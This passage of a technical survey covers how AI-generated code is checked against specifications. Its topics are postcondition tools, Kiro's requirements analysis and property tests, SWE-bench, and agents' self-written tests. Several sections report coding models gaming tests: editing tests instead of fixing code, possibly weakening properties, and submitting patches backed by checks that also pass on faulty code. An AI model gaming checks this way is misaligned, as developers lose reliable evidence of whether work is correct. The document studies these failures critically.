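| | nl2postcond, general | 24 | 17 | 61 | 25 |
| | nl2postcond, simple | 21 | 62 | 26 | 18 |
| Defects4J | Expecto | 42 | 401 | 24 | 34 |
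| | nl2postcond, general | 6 | 224 | 53 | 218 |
| | nl2postcond, simple | 14 | 220 | 95 | 172 |

Expecto produced about 1.2 times as many successful specifications as nl2postcond on HumanEval+, 2.5 to 2.8 times as many on APPS, and 3 to 7 times as many on Defects4J. Despite its large lead on Defects4J, Expecto succeeded on only 8% of the methods there, and 80% of its specifications accepted the correct runs but missed the bug.

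Part of Expecto's advantage on the contest problems came from checking its work against three correct input-output pairs per problem, a check nl2postcond didn't have. Without the pairs, Expecto succeeded on 93 problems in HumanEval+ and 40 in APPS, which still beat nl2postcond, but by a smaller margin.

Writing the specification in parts mostly prevented unusable results. On APPS, writing everything at once produced 88 unusable specifications (the table's last column), and working from the top down reduced this to 5. Successes rose from 26 to 43, but specifications that were too weak rose from 11 to 71. Expecto starts with a specification that accepts everything and adds conditions, so if it gets stuck halfway, the result tends to be too weak. Trying several candidates at each step raised successes to 59 but took about 27 model calls per problem instead of 6.

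As a gate, Expecto rarely blocks good work, but its specification can miss the relevant bug, and a developer who sees how detailed and formal it is may not suspect this.

### The examples have to be right, and there have to be enough

Computing any of these scores requires a set of correct outputs. Benchmarks have hundreds per problem, while someone making a new request may provide two or three. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested 24 models on 40 newly written tasks, and no model formalized all 40 correctly. Adding automatically generated tests to the handmade ones showed that some conditions that had seemed correct were wrong.

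Lee and Heo's showcase example from Defects4J has this kind of fault. The function counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n* and had a bug involving very large results. Expecto's specification detects the bug, but it also requires the function to return no value whenever *n* exceeds 66. In the function's comment, 66 is only the largest *n* for which every result fits in the number format. There are 100 ways to choose one item from 100, which fits, so the specification would reject a correct answer.

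Tests also tend to contain only valid inputs, so they can't reveal that a specification is missing a precondition, which states what inputs a function has to handle. Prasetya and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list, which only makes sense if the list isn't empty. Without that precondition, a tool that generates inputs automatically will try the empty list and wrongly report a bug. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) has models write preconditions as well, so that automatic verification tools can find bugs without such false alarms.

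### Wrong answers that resemble real mistakes

A check can also get a high strength score because the altered outputs are easy to reject. Endres and colleagues saw this in their data, where postconditions rejected a smaller share of the programs that GPT-3.5 had got wrong by accident than of the full set, which included deliberate errors. For type checks, the share was 27% for the full set and 14% for the accidental errors.

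A specification's strength is the share of wrong answers it rejects, so it depends on which wrong answers are tested. *SpecRL* gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, or -1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. For the list [3,1,4,1,5], it rejects 3 but accepts 100 and 14 (the sum of the list). It also accepts 99 for the empty list, so its strength on these four wrong answers is 1/4. Also requiring the result to come from the list raises this to 3/4. If the wrong answers had all been numbers from the list smaller than 5, the weak specification would have scored 1.

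For HumanEval+ and APPS, Lee and Heo made wrong outputs by shuffling the correct ones, so each input got answers that belonged to other inputs. This keeps the format right, but some shuffled answers are correct by chance, especially when the only options are "YES" and "NO", which is one reason for the lenient 50% threshold. Real bugs also often produce answers much closer to the correct one than shuffling does. This may partly explain the low success rate on Defects4J, the only one of the three benchmarks with real bugs. Its harder code probably also contributes, since many of its methods depend on the state of Java objects, and a bug can involve several methods that don't all reveal it.

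### Newer models

Better models still often write postconditions that are correct but too weak to reject all faulty code. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with an average of about 24 faulty versions of each. It counts a set of postconditions as complete only if the set is correct and rejects every faulty version. On a single attempt, GPT-5 wrote correct postconditions 48.3% of the time and complete ones 25.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 62.9% and 20.7%.

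In a sample of incorrect postconditions, 54% were wrong because the model had misused the specification language. Adding a short guide to the language to the prompt raised the share of Claude's postcondition sets that were correct to 81.4%, but the share that were complete rose only to 28.3%. When correct postconditions missed a fault, it was usually because, as in 2024, they limited the result to a type, a range or a few special cases without specifying what it should be.

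Feedback on each attempt helps more. In *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes a postcondition, learns whether it passed the tests and how many faulty programs it rejected, and tries again. On HumanEval+ this produced correct postconditions 99.4% of the time, with an average strength of 89.6%. In one problem, the function must return the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or -1 if there is none. A simpler version, which only retried after failures, kept producing assertions that began "the result is -1 or", so a program that always returned -1 would pass. The full method let the model try out ideas before submitting one, and the model eventually wrote a postcondition that allowed -1 only when no number qualifies. But it had the function's code, its tests and the faulty versions to learn from, none of which a user with a new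 request would have.

A specification that rejects every alteration may still rest on a misreading. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the entry criteria of clinical trials into a Dafny predicate and another write a program to satisfy it. When both worked from the same list of extracted facts, the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the verifier rejected every altered specification. Neither result would have revealed a mistake in the shared list.

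Maji then had the model writing the predicate and the model writing the program each read the original text separately. When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, the two sides agreed on 54 of 91 documents. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the predicate and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the program, they agreed on 34.4%. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told one side to follow the wording literally and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. One case was first counted as agreement even though the program, written by the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, simply called the predicate it was supposed to satisfy.

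## Kiro: requirements turned into logic and property tests

A postcondition covers one function, but people usually ask agents for whole features. In spec-driven development, a person and an agent first write down what the feature should do, and the agent then plans and codes from that document. Amazon built its coding tool Kiro around this practice and released a preview in July 2025. According to Kiro's documentation, the agent writes three files before the code: `requirements.md` for the conditions the feature must meet, `design.md` for the architecture and `tasks.md` for the steps. In the standard workflow, the developer approves each file before the agent writes the next.

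GitHub's Spec Kit works similarly but adds a file of principles that apply to every change. According to *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025), Spec Kit tracks open questions and violated principles in checklists inside the files. A model interprets those checklists, so nothing guarantees that the agent follows them. Kiro's requirements also start as prose, but Kiro can translate them into logic, which a solver checks before coding begins, and into tests that run against the finished code.

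The practice has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. They separately counted another 98,574 files from Kiro.

### Sentence patterns

Kiro writes requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a small set of sentence patterns in which a keyword introduces the condition and SHALL introduces what the system must do.

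| Pattern | Applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword | Always | The system SHALL NOT put any order on backorder |
| WHEN | At an event | WHEN a customer cancels an order, the system SHALL refund it |
| WHILE | As long as a state lasts | WHILE an order is canceled, the system SHALL NOT ship it |
| IF, THEN | In case of an error or other unwanted situation | IF the order doesn't exist, THEN the system SHALL show an error |
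| WHERE | If the product has an optional feature | WHERE the shop offers gift wrapping, the system SHALL ask about it |

The patterns separate the condition from the response, which makes the sentences easier to translate into logic. They don't make the wording within each part precise. For example, "WHEN a user searches, the system SHALL respond quickly" is correct EARS, but nobody can test it until someone defines "quickly".

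### Rewriting the requirements

Since May 2026, Kiro has offered an optional step called requirements analysis, which checks the requirements for faults before the design stage. *Requirements analysis*, a post by Kiro's engineers, starts from the same premise as Lahiri, that only the user knows whether a specification is right. But some faults don't depend on what the user wants. For example, no program can satisfy two requirements that contradict each other.

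The analysis begins with a language model rewriting criteria that are too vague to test, or that prescribe a technique instead of a result. The engineers' example is a feature that lets a landlord delete a property from an online platform. The first draft has five criteria, roughly as follows:

1. Ask the owner to confirm.
2. After confirmation, remove the record.
3. Show a message and return to the list of properties.
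4. Use soft deletion, so that the record stays in the database for audits but users can't see it.
5. Refuse if the property belongs to someone else.

The second and fourth criteria conflict if "remove" means "erase". The fourth also names a technique, soft deletion, instead of describing what people can observe. In the rewritten version, the platform marks the record as deleted, hides it from users and keeps it available to administrators and auditors. The model also looks for conditions that could prevent a successful deletion, and adds three criteria for cases the draft left out. The platform must block the deletion of a property with active leases, show an error if the property doesn't exist, and return to the previous view if the owner cancels.

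Some of these changes are product decisions. Nobody had mentioned leases, and a landlord may well want to delete a building that was sold with tenants in it. On its own, the model also resolved the conflict between erasing and hiding, so a developer who disagrees has to notice the new wording.

Read literally, the new list also contains a conflict. When an owner confirms the deletion of a property with active leases, one criterion requires the platform to mark the record as deleted and another requires it to reject the deletion. A human reader will take the second as an exception to the first, but in plain logic an exception exists only if somebody writes it into the rule. The engineers acknowledge that rewriting can't guarantee consistency, and leave that to the later stages.

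### Several translations of one sentence

Next, a language model translates the requirements into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers. The translation declares the events, states and outputs the requirements mention, and turns each criterion into an implication, a statement of the form "if A, then B". It also adds unstated background facts, such as that a duration can't be negative. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* names cvc5 as a solver that Amazon has begun using for this work in Kiro.

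The draft's instruction to "remove the record" has at least two translations. With simple names for the conditions, they are:

```
(=> deletion_confirmed (not record_exists))
(=> deletion_confirmed (and record_exists (not visible_to_users)))
```

In SMT-LIB, the symbol for "implies", `=>`, comes before the two statements it connects. The top line means that after confirmation the record no longer exists, and the bottom line means that it exists but users can't see it.

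A language model's output varies between attempts, so it may produce either version. Kiro uses this variation by having the model translate each criterion several times. The solver then groups the translations by logical equivalence. It searches for a situation that makes one translation true and another false, and if there is none, the two go into the same group, however different they look. Here it would easily find one. If the owner has confirmed and the record still exists but users can't see it, the top line is false and the bottom line is true.

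How widely the translations spread over the groups determines what happens next. Kiro measures the spread by semantic entropy, usually defined as

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of translations in group *i*. Two configurable thresholds separate low, middling and high values. With thresholds of 0.5 and 2, chosen here only for illustration, ten translations could lead to these outcomes:

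| Groups | H | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0 | Kiro accepts the translation |
| Nine and one | 0.47 | Kiro accepts the majority's translation |
| Five and five | 1 | Kiro asks the user |
| Ten groups of one | 3.32 | Kiro uses none of them, and the sentence needs rewording |

Kiro finds the situations in which the two leading translations differ, then asks the developer about the difference in plain language. This is a form of back-translation, which turns a formal check back into plain language so that someone can compare it with the request. In the deletion example, Kiro asks whether the record should be removed entirely, or hidden from users and kept for audits. Option A always keeps the requirement as it is, and option B changes it. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, the developer can also type a different answer, or dismiss the question if the ambiguity is intentional.

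Like TiCoder, Kiro builds its questions from disagreements, but it compares formulas for single sentences instead of complete programs. This takes much less computation and works before any code exists. Neither tool can catch a misreading that the model makes every time, because it produces no disagreement. When the formulas split nine to one, Kiro discards the one, which could be what the user meant. Kiro can also let a second model answer the questions without consulting the user.

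### Five rules for an order system

With a formula for each requirement, the solver can look for contradictions and gaps. The engineers demonstrate this on five rules for an online shop. In simplified notation they are:

```
R1: submitted and in_stock      => fulfilled
R2: submitted and not in_stock  => backordered
R3: not backordered
R4: canceled                    => refunded
R5: canceled_and_refunded       => not fulfilled
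```

In R1, R2 and R4, `submitted` and `canceled` are events, things a customer has just done. In R5, `canceled_and_refunded` is a state of the order.

A useful check tests whether all five rules can be true together when a particular condition holds. Without that condition, the rules would pass because they are all true when nobody is submitting an order, since an implication is true if its condition is false. For R2, the condition is that a customer has submitted an order for something out of stock. R2 then requires a backorder and R3 forbids it, so the solver reports that no outcome satisfies all the rules and returns the smallest set responsible, {R2, R3}. Dropping either rule removes the contradiction.

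A careful reader would probably have noticed that conflict. The next one appears only if a customer resubmits an order that the shop has already canceled and refunded. The item may or may not be in stock, so the solver considers both cases.

| Stock | What the rules demand | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| In stock | R1 requires the shop to fulfill the order and R5 forbids it | {R1, R5} |
| Out of stock | R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids it | {R2, R3} |

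No program can obey the rules in either case.

The solver also looks for situations that the rules don't cover. If nobody has just submitted or canceled an order, and the order isn't in the canceled-and-refunded state, then R1, R2, R4 and R5 don't apply. R3 still applies, but it only rules out a backorder. The formulas would let the shop fulfill an order that nobody had submitted, since no rule makes `fulfilled` false.

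Fixing one conflict can allow new behavior. If the developer deletes R3, a canceled and refunded order can go on backorder when the customer resubmits it, because R5 only forbids fulfilling it. Kiro can find cases like this by sampling examples of what the rules allow and forbid, and asking the developer whether they are right. There are usually far too many to show, so a language model picks the ones that seem surprising given the purpose of the feature. Kiro will not show a case that looks normal to the model but wrong to the user.

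SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026) overstates what the solver proves, because no code exists yet when the solver runs. After the developer answers the questions, a language model rewrites the requirements, still in prose, and the agent works from those. The agent can still misread or forget a sentence even if the formulas contain no contradictions.

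The solver also cannot check whether the formulas match what the requirements mean. In *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest*, Miller (2026), who works on automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services, describes one requirement to notify users of all account changes and another that lets them opt out of notifications. Miller says that a solver can prove that these contradict each other. It can if the second requirement is translated as letting users opt out of all notifications. If "notifications" in that requirement means marketing messages, there is no contradiction.

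### Facts that nobody writes down

The engineers report that models are quite good at translating individual criteria as written. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Norheim and colleagues, from MIT and Airbus, which found only weak evidence that models could formalize requirements. They think the larger problem is what people in a field don't write down because they already know it. For example, no one can cancel an order that hasn't been submitted, and a shop can't refund the same payment twice.

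A person reads requirements with such facts in mind. The solver considers every combination of values that the formulas allow, including many that could never occur. The conflict {R1, R5} depends on a customer resubmitting a canceled and refunded order. In a shop where that is impossible, the conflict is a false alarm. The following background fact removes it:

```
canceled_and_refunded => not submitted
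```

But if the shop does allow resubmission, adding this line hides a real conflict, because it rules out the situation in which the conflict occurs. A false fact like this means the developer gets no question about the conflict, whereas a missing fact wastes some of their time on a pointless question.

Kiro has the model suggest background facts several times and keeps those that come up often enough. This should work for facts that hold in nearly every shop, but less well for a particular shop's policies, which the model may never have seen and which may differ from the common assumption. The engineers say that most of the potential improvement lies in better models of the domain, but someone still has to supply the facts.

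### Testing properties on random inputs

Kiro's other executable check, property-based testing, runs after requirements analysis, once there is code. The technique began more than two decades ago with QuickCheck, a tool for the Haskell programming language. QuickCheck generates many random inputs to check whether any of them break a stated property.

EARS requirements often translate readily into properties, since both describe what should happen whenever a condition holds. During the design phase, Kiro extracts properties from the requirements, decides which ones it can test and links each to the requirement it came from. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses a traffic-light simulator as an example. One requirement is that two directions must never be green at the same time, which becomes the property that after any sequence of operations, at most one light is green. A simplified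 test looks like this:

```
@given(lists(operations))
def test_at_most_one_green(ops):
    lights = TrafficLights()
    for op in ops:
        lights.apply(op)
        assert lights.count_green() <= 1
```

The top line makes Hypothesis, a Python testing library, generate random lists of operations, such as changing a light or ending an emergency. For each list, the test applies the operations one at a time and counts the green lights after every step. Hypothesis tries 100 lists.

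The property is correct but incomplete, because a simulator that kept every light red forever would pass. The test needs a second property requiring that each direction get a green light at some point. The post shows three of the generated input lists, and none contains a command to turn a light green, so those three barely test the first property.

Kiro looks for a few common kinds of property. Some, like the traffic-light rule, must hold at every step. Others require that repeating an operation change nothing further, so deleting a record twice should have the same effect as deleting it once. A "round trip" property requires that a program read back the same value it saved.

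In *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, Dakwala describes a failed round-trip test of code that Kiro wrote for a chat application. The code stored users' API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access online services, under each provider's name. The property was that saving a key under any name and then loading it should return the same key. On the 75th attempt, the test saved a key under the name `__proto__` and got back an empty object.

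In JavaScript, `__proto__` refers to an object's hidden link to another object, from which it inherits data and functions. JavaScript ignored the attempt to replace that link with text, so the program never stored the key. Dakwala says that nobody could have exploited the bug in this code, but that later changes might have made it dangerous. The fix was to store the keys in an object without such a link.

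Purely random testing would almost never have found this, because there are about 600 quadrillion strings of nine ordinary keyboard characters. Kiro used a testing library called fast-check, whose developers knew that `__proto__` causes trouble and had built it into the generator. So the test drew on other programmers' experience, which helps with familiar kinds of bug but not with a mistake peculiar to one company's business rules.

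In a step called shrinking, the testing library simplifies a failing input as far as it can while the test still fails. Here it reduced the key to a blank string but kept the name `__proto__`, which shows that the name causes the problem and the key doesn't matter. In another of Kiro's examples, a function was supposed to combine two search trees, which store sorted values. Shrinking reduced the large input that first failed to two trees that each contained only the number 0, which makes it fairly obvious that the function mishandles duplicates.

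When a test fails, the fault may lie in the code, the property or the requirement. Kiro can repair the code automatically or let the developer choose which of the three to change. Swaminathan and Ilinca write in *Kiro is generally available* that models often "game" ordinary tests by changing them instead of fixing the code, and they present property-based testing as a remedy. Random inputs make it harder to pass the tests with code that handles only specific examples, but an agent could still weaken a property. The developer can check for this by comparing the property with the requirement it is linked to.

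Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes other limits. A weak or wrong property will pass even when the behavior is wrong. Some requirements don't yield a useful property, especially if they depend on outside services or on behavior that varies from run to run. Kiro also makes the tests optional by default, so they become a gate only if the developer runs them and requires them to pass.

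### How much do vague prompts matter?

Kiro's engineers support their case for requirements analysis with two studies of unclear prompts. The first, *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4 to rewrite the problems in HumanEval and MBPP to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten problems, and seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, then tried to solve them. GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original HumanEval problems, 45.1% of the incomplete ones, 34.8% of the ambiguous ones and 6.7% of the contradictory ones.

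The engineers quote the study's summary that 60–90% of the code that ran was wrong. On HumanEval, that range fits only the contradictory prompts, for which 61–89% of the programs ran but failed a test. The range was 38–65% for ambiguous prompts, 31–60% for incomplete ones, and 11–46% for the original prompts.

Larbi and colleagues also scored every program on the original tests, so a program could fail because it followed the altered prompt. One original problem is to write a function that swaps upper and lower case. The "contradictory" version is a clear request for a different function, which capitalizes lowercase letters and leaves uppercase ones alone. Any program that fulfills this request fails the original tests. The study shows that changing a prompt changes the program, but its largest drops in score are poor evidence that models misunderstand what people want.

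A less prominent result supports Kiro's design better. When Larbi and colleagues asked the models which prompts were clear, the best score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agrees with *Clarity Is Not Assumed* and favors comparing translations, as Kiro does.

In the second study, *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three applications, which explained code, gave travel advice and wrote product descriptions, and left half of each application's requirements out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning travelers about the weather. EARS makes people write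 down these conditional requirements.

A model may correctly guess a requirement that the prompt leaves out, but its next version may not. When the researchers moved the same prompts to a newer version of a model, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. But models also met a smaller share of requirements when the prompt stated many at once. They met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. This is a problem for a tool that turns five criteria into eight, although current models probably handle long lists better.

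The *SWE-Clar* experiments showed that missing requirements still matter for agents in 2026. Neither that benchmark nor the two studies tested whether Kiro's analysis finds the missing requirements that matter.

### The case against, and Amazon's reply

Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and wrote about them on Martin Fowler's website. When asked to fix a small bug, Kiro produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit generated so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. The documents also gave less control over the agent than they seemed to. Once, Spec Kit's research step correctly described classes that already existed in the project, but the agent mistook the descriptions for instructions and created the classes again.

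Böckeler also sees a parallel with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from structured descriptions. It never caught on for business software because it was too rigid and too much work. Language models remove some of the rigidity, but they can produce different code from the same text, and prose lacks the fixed structure that let older tools check whether a description was complete and consistent. Böckeler still finds it valuable in many situations to write some kind of specification first, but objects to using one elaborate procedure for problems of every size.

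Amazon concedes part of this in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, where Sharma writes that approving every step can be more process than a well-understood feature needs. Kiro now has a quick mode that asks two to four questions and then writes the requirements, design and tasks in one go. Developers don't have to read three documents in turn, but they also lose those chances to catch a mistake. Kiro's documentation recommends requirements analysis for these sessions in particular, because no one has reviewed the requirements.

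For bugs there is a separate workflow. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* explains it with a function that deletes a value from a search tree and crashes on trees of a certain shape. Kiro first states the condition *C* under which the bug occurs and the postcondition *P* that a correct deletion must satisfy. It then tests two properties:

- If *C* holds, the repaired function satisfies *P*.
- If *C* doesn't hold, the repaired function does exactly what the old one did.

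Kiro writes both sets of tests before the repair and runs them on the faulty code. The tests for the first property should fail, which confirms that Kiro has located the bug, and the tests for the second should pass. After the repair, both sets should pass. The second property deals neatly with unstated requirements, because the old program serves as the specification for everything that should stay the same. However, this also preserves any other bugs the old program had. The engineers say that performance problems and bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations are harder to express this way.

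This should stop an agent from rewriting half the program to fix one function. It does less to reduce the paperwork, since Kiro still writes three documents for the one-line repair in the example. Requirements analysis seems to address that complaint better, because a developer can answer a two-option question without rereading the whole file. Property tests partly address the complaint that agents ignore instructions, at least for instructions that yield a property.

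It is still unclear whether all this leads to better software. Agarwal and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analyzed Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and reviewing took more effort. Many used specifications only for some work, mainly new features.

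Experiments on spec-driven development are scarce. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran Spec Kit 128 times on 32 features, with and without extra steps that check the documents against the existing code. These steps raised the quality score given by a judging model by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both versions were spec-driven, so the experiment didn't test whether either works better than simply prompting an agent. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) followed 14 engineers who used Spec Kit for four months, but this was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

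Agarwal and colleagues also found that many specifications contained implementation details, which may help the agent but go out of date as the code changes. Their interviewees mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change. If someone later edits the code without updating the requirements, a saved property test may still catch the difference, but the requirements that never became tests will be wrong.

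## SWE-bench: bug reports turned into tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, contains thousands of bug reports along with developers' tests. The reports are rougher than the requirements Kiro derives its tests from, which an agent has already put into a fixed form. A user describes what went wrong, and a developer decides what the program should have done and writes a test for it. SWE-bench and its successors are probably the largest public record of plain-language requests whose solutions are checked by tests.

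GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, calls a bug report an issue and a proposed code change a pull request. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each code change and dropped any that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

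For each task, the agent gets the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. SWE-bench then checks the patch by running held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

### Two groups of tests

A patch has to pass two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They represent the request.
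- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They represent what already worked, which people rarely mention in a bug report.

Tests of existing behavior usually far outnumber fail-to-pass tests. A typical task has 51 tests of existing behavior, while 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. Kiro's tests for unchanged behavior serve the same purpose, but SWE-bench can only check existing behavior that already had a test.

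One task involves Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue described how Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting was on, and it included examples and pointed to the suspect code. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the developers' fix checks the setting first. SWE-Llama's patch failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The issue described only what happened with the setting on, so the test required behavior that the request didn't mention.

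In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. The 500 tasks it selected became SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on this set had reached 80.9%.

### Writing the test first

SWE-bench has tests because developers had already fixed the bugs it uses. For a new bug report, someone has to write the test, and in test-driven development they do this before writing the fix.

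A bug in Django, a framework for building websites, shows how this works. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The cause was the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, `$` matches the end of a text but also the position just before a final line break. A test for this could be:

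```
def test_rejects_trailing_newline():
    with pytest.raises(ValidationError):
        ASCIIUsernameValidator()("alice\n")
```

The workflow then has four steps:

1. The agent or a person writes the test from the report.
2. They run it on the unchanged code, where it should fail because Django accepts the name. If it passes, it doesn't reproduce the bug.
3. The agent edits the code but not the test.
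4. The new test and all the existing tests must pass.

The correct fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string. A validator that rejected every username would also pass the new test, but the existing tests should catch that. Django has a second validator, for names in other alphabets, with the same faulty pattern. An agent that repaired only the first would pass the new test, which never calls the second, and the existing tests might not catch the omission.

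*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this workflow. One agent reads the code and proposes a patch, and the system runs the tests. For each test that still fails, another agent steps through the program with a debugger and reports the cause. The first agent uses the reports to write a new patch, for up to ten rounds. The researchers ran the system on SWE-bench Verified, once with the benchmark's own tests and once with tests that Claude 4 Sonnet had written from the issue. GPT-5 did everything else in both runs.

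| Tests given to TDFlow | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the project's developers | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Written by a model | 68.0% | $4.12 |

TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks where all the model's tests were valid, meaning they failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Han and colleagues conclude that agents can already satisfy good tests about as well as people can, and that the bottleneck is writing the tests.

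The results support a weaker version of this claim. The developers' tests were also used to grade the patches, so the 94.3% measures how often the system can satisfy tests that it is allowed to read. Three programmers inspected 800 runs that used the developers' tests, on Verified and a smaller version of SWE-bench, and found gaming in only 7. The 93.3% comes from tasks on which a model wrote only valid tests, which are probably the clearer and easier ones. Han and colleagues also couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks.

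### What agents' own tests show

Many agents write tests without following a strict workflow. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) examined how six models worked on SWE-bench Verified when the prompt only suggested testing edge cases.

| Model | Tasks on which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
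| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every task and solved 359 of 500, the same number as before, gaining 27 tasks and losing 27 others. When they told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek solved 9 fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of several percentage points.

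One reason may be that these files often print values instead of checking them. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and only 5 assertions. A printed value doesn't pass or fail, so the agent has to judge whether it looks right.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often a pass on an agent's own check is evidence that a bug is fixed. They recorded 3,730 checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran in 643 attempts to repair 110 bugs, then repeated each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare this way, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so those passes were no evidence that the bug was gone. In their example, a date-formatting function handles regional formats wrongly, and a test that the function returns text passes whether or not the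 bug is fixed.

In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch when all its comparable passing checks were of this kind. Other checks would be too strict to serve as acceptance checks. Of the 1,377 that distinguished the faulty code from the agent's patch, 26.9% rejected the developers' fix because they depended on details of the agent's solution.

Xu and Wu then told the agent whether each passing check would also have passed on the faulty code. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended without relevant evidence, compared with 21.4% when the agent got only a general reminder to test the reported behavior. But the share of bugs it repaired hardly changed, at 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder. Better tests can still help someone decide whether to accept a patch. *SWT-Bench* (2024) kept only the patches that made an agent's own failing test pass, which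 doubled the share of patches that were correct. Agents were much weaker then, so there were more bad patches to remove.

Finding an input that exposes a fault is harder than writing a valid test. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* gave 12 models 173 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems, most of which worked on most inputs. When told that a program had a bug, the models wrote a valid test input 86.4% of the time, but only 61.3% of their inputs exposed the bug. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80%. Once the models had found an input that exposed the bug, they usually predicted the right output. When they first had to decide whether there was a bug, they succeeded just under half the time.

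On real projects, the share of valid tests varies widely between systems. In *REAgent* (2026), simply asking a model for tests produced correct ones 12.97% of the time, and a more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5-mini reached 72.7%, where a test only had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' fix.

### The same misreading in the code and the test

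A test can fail on the faulty code, as the workflow demands, and still require the wrong behavior. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* illustrates this with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out the brackets around certain denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. The developers fixed the rule that decides when brackets are necessary. A wrong patch left that rule alone and simplified the formula before printing it, so that it no longer needed the brackets. Three possible tests treat these patches differently:

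| Test | Faulty code | Developers' fix | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output for two formulas must match exactly | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The output must differ from the faulty text | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The output must be the simplified formula | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The second test is too weak. The third is both too weak and too strict. An agent that thinks SymPy should have simplified the formula could easily write both this test and the wrong patch, and because the patch would pass the test, both would seem correct.

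An experiment measured how often this happens by having one agent write both a patch and a test for each of 433 SWE-bench issues. The patch was wrong in 38% of cases and the test in 28%. Both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were unrelated. This fits a shared misreading but doesn't prove it, because some issues are harder or vaguer than others, and two agents working separately would also tend to fail on the same ones.

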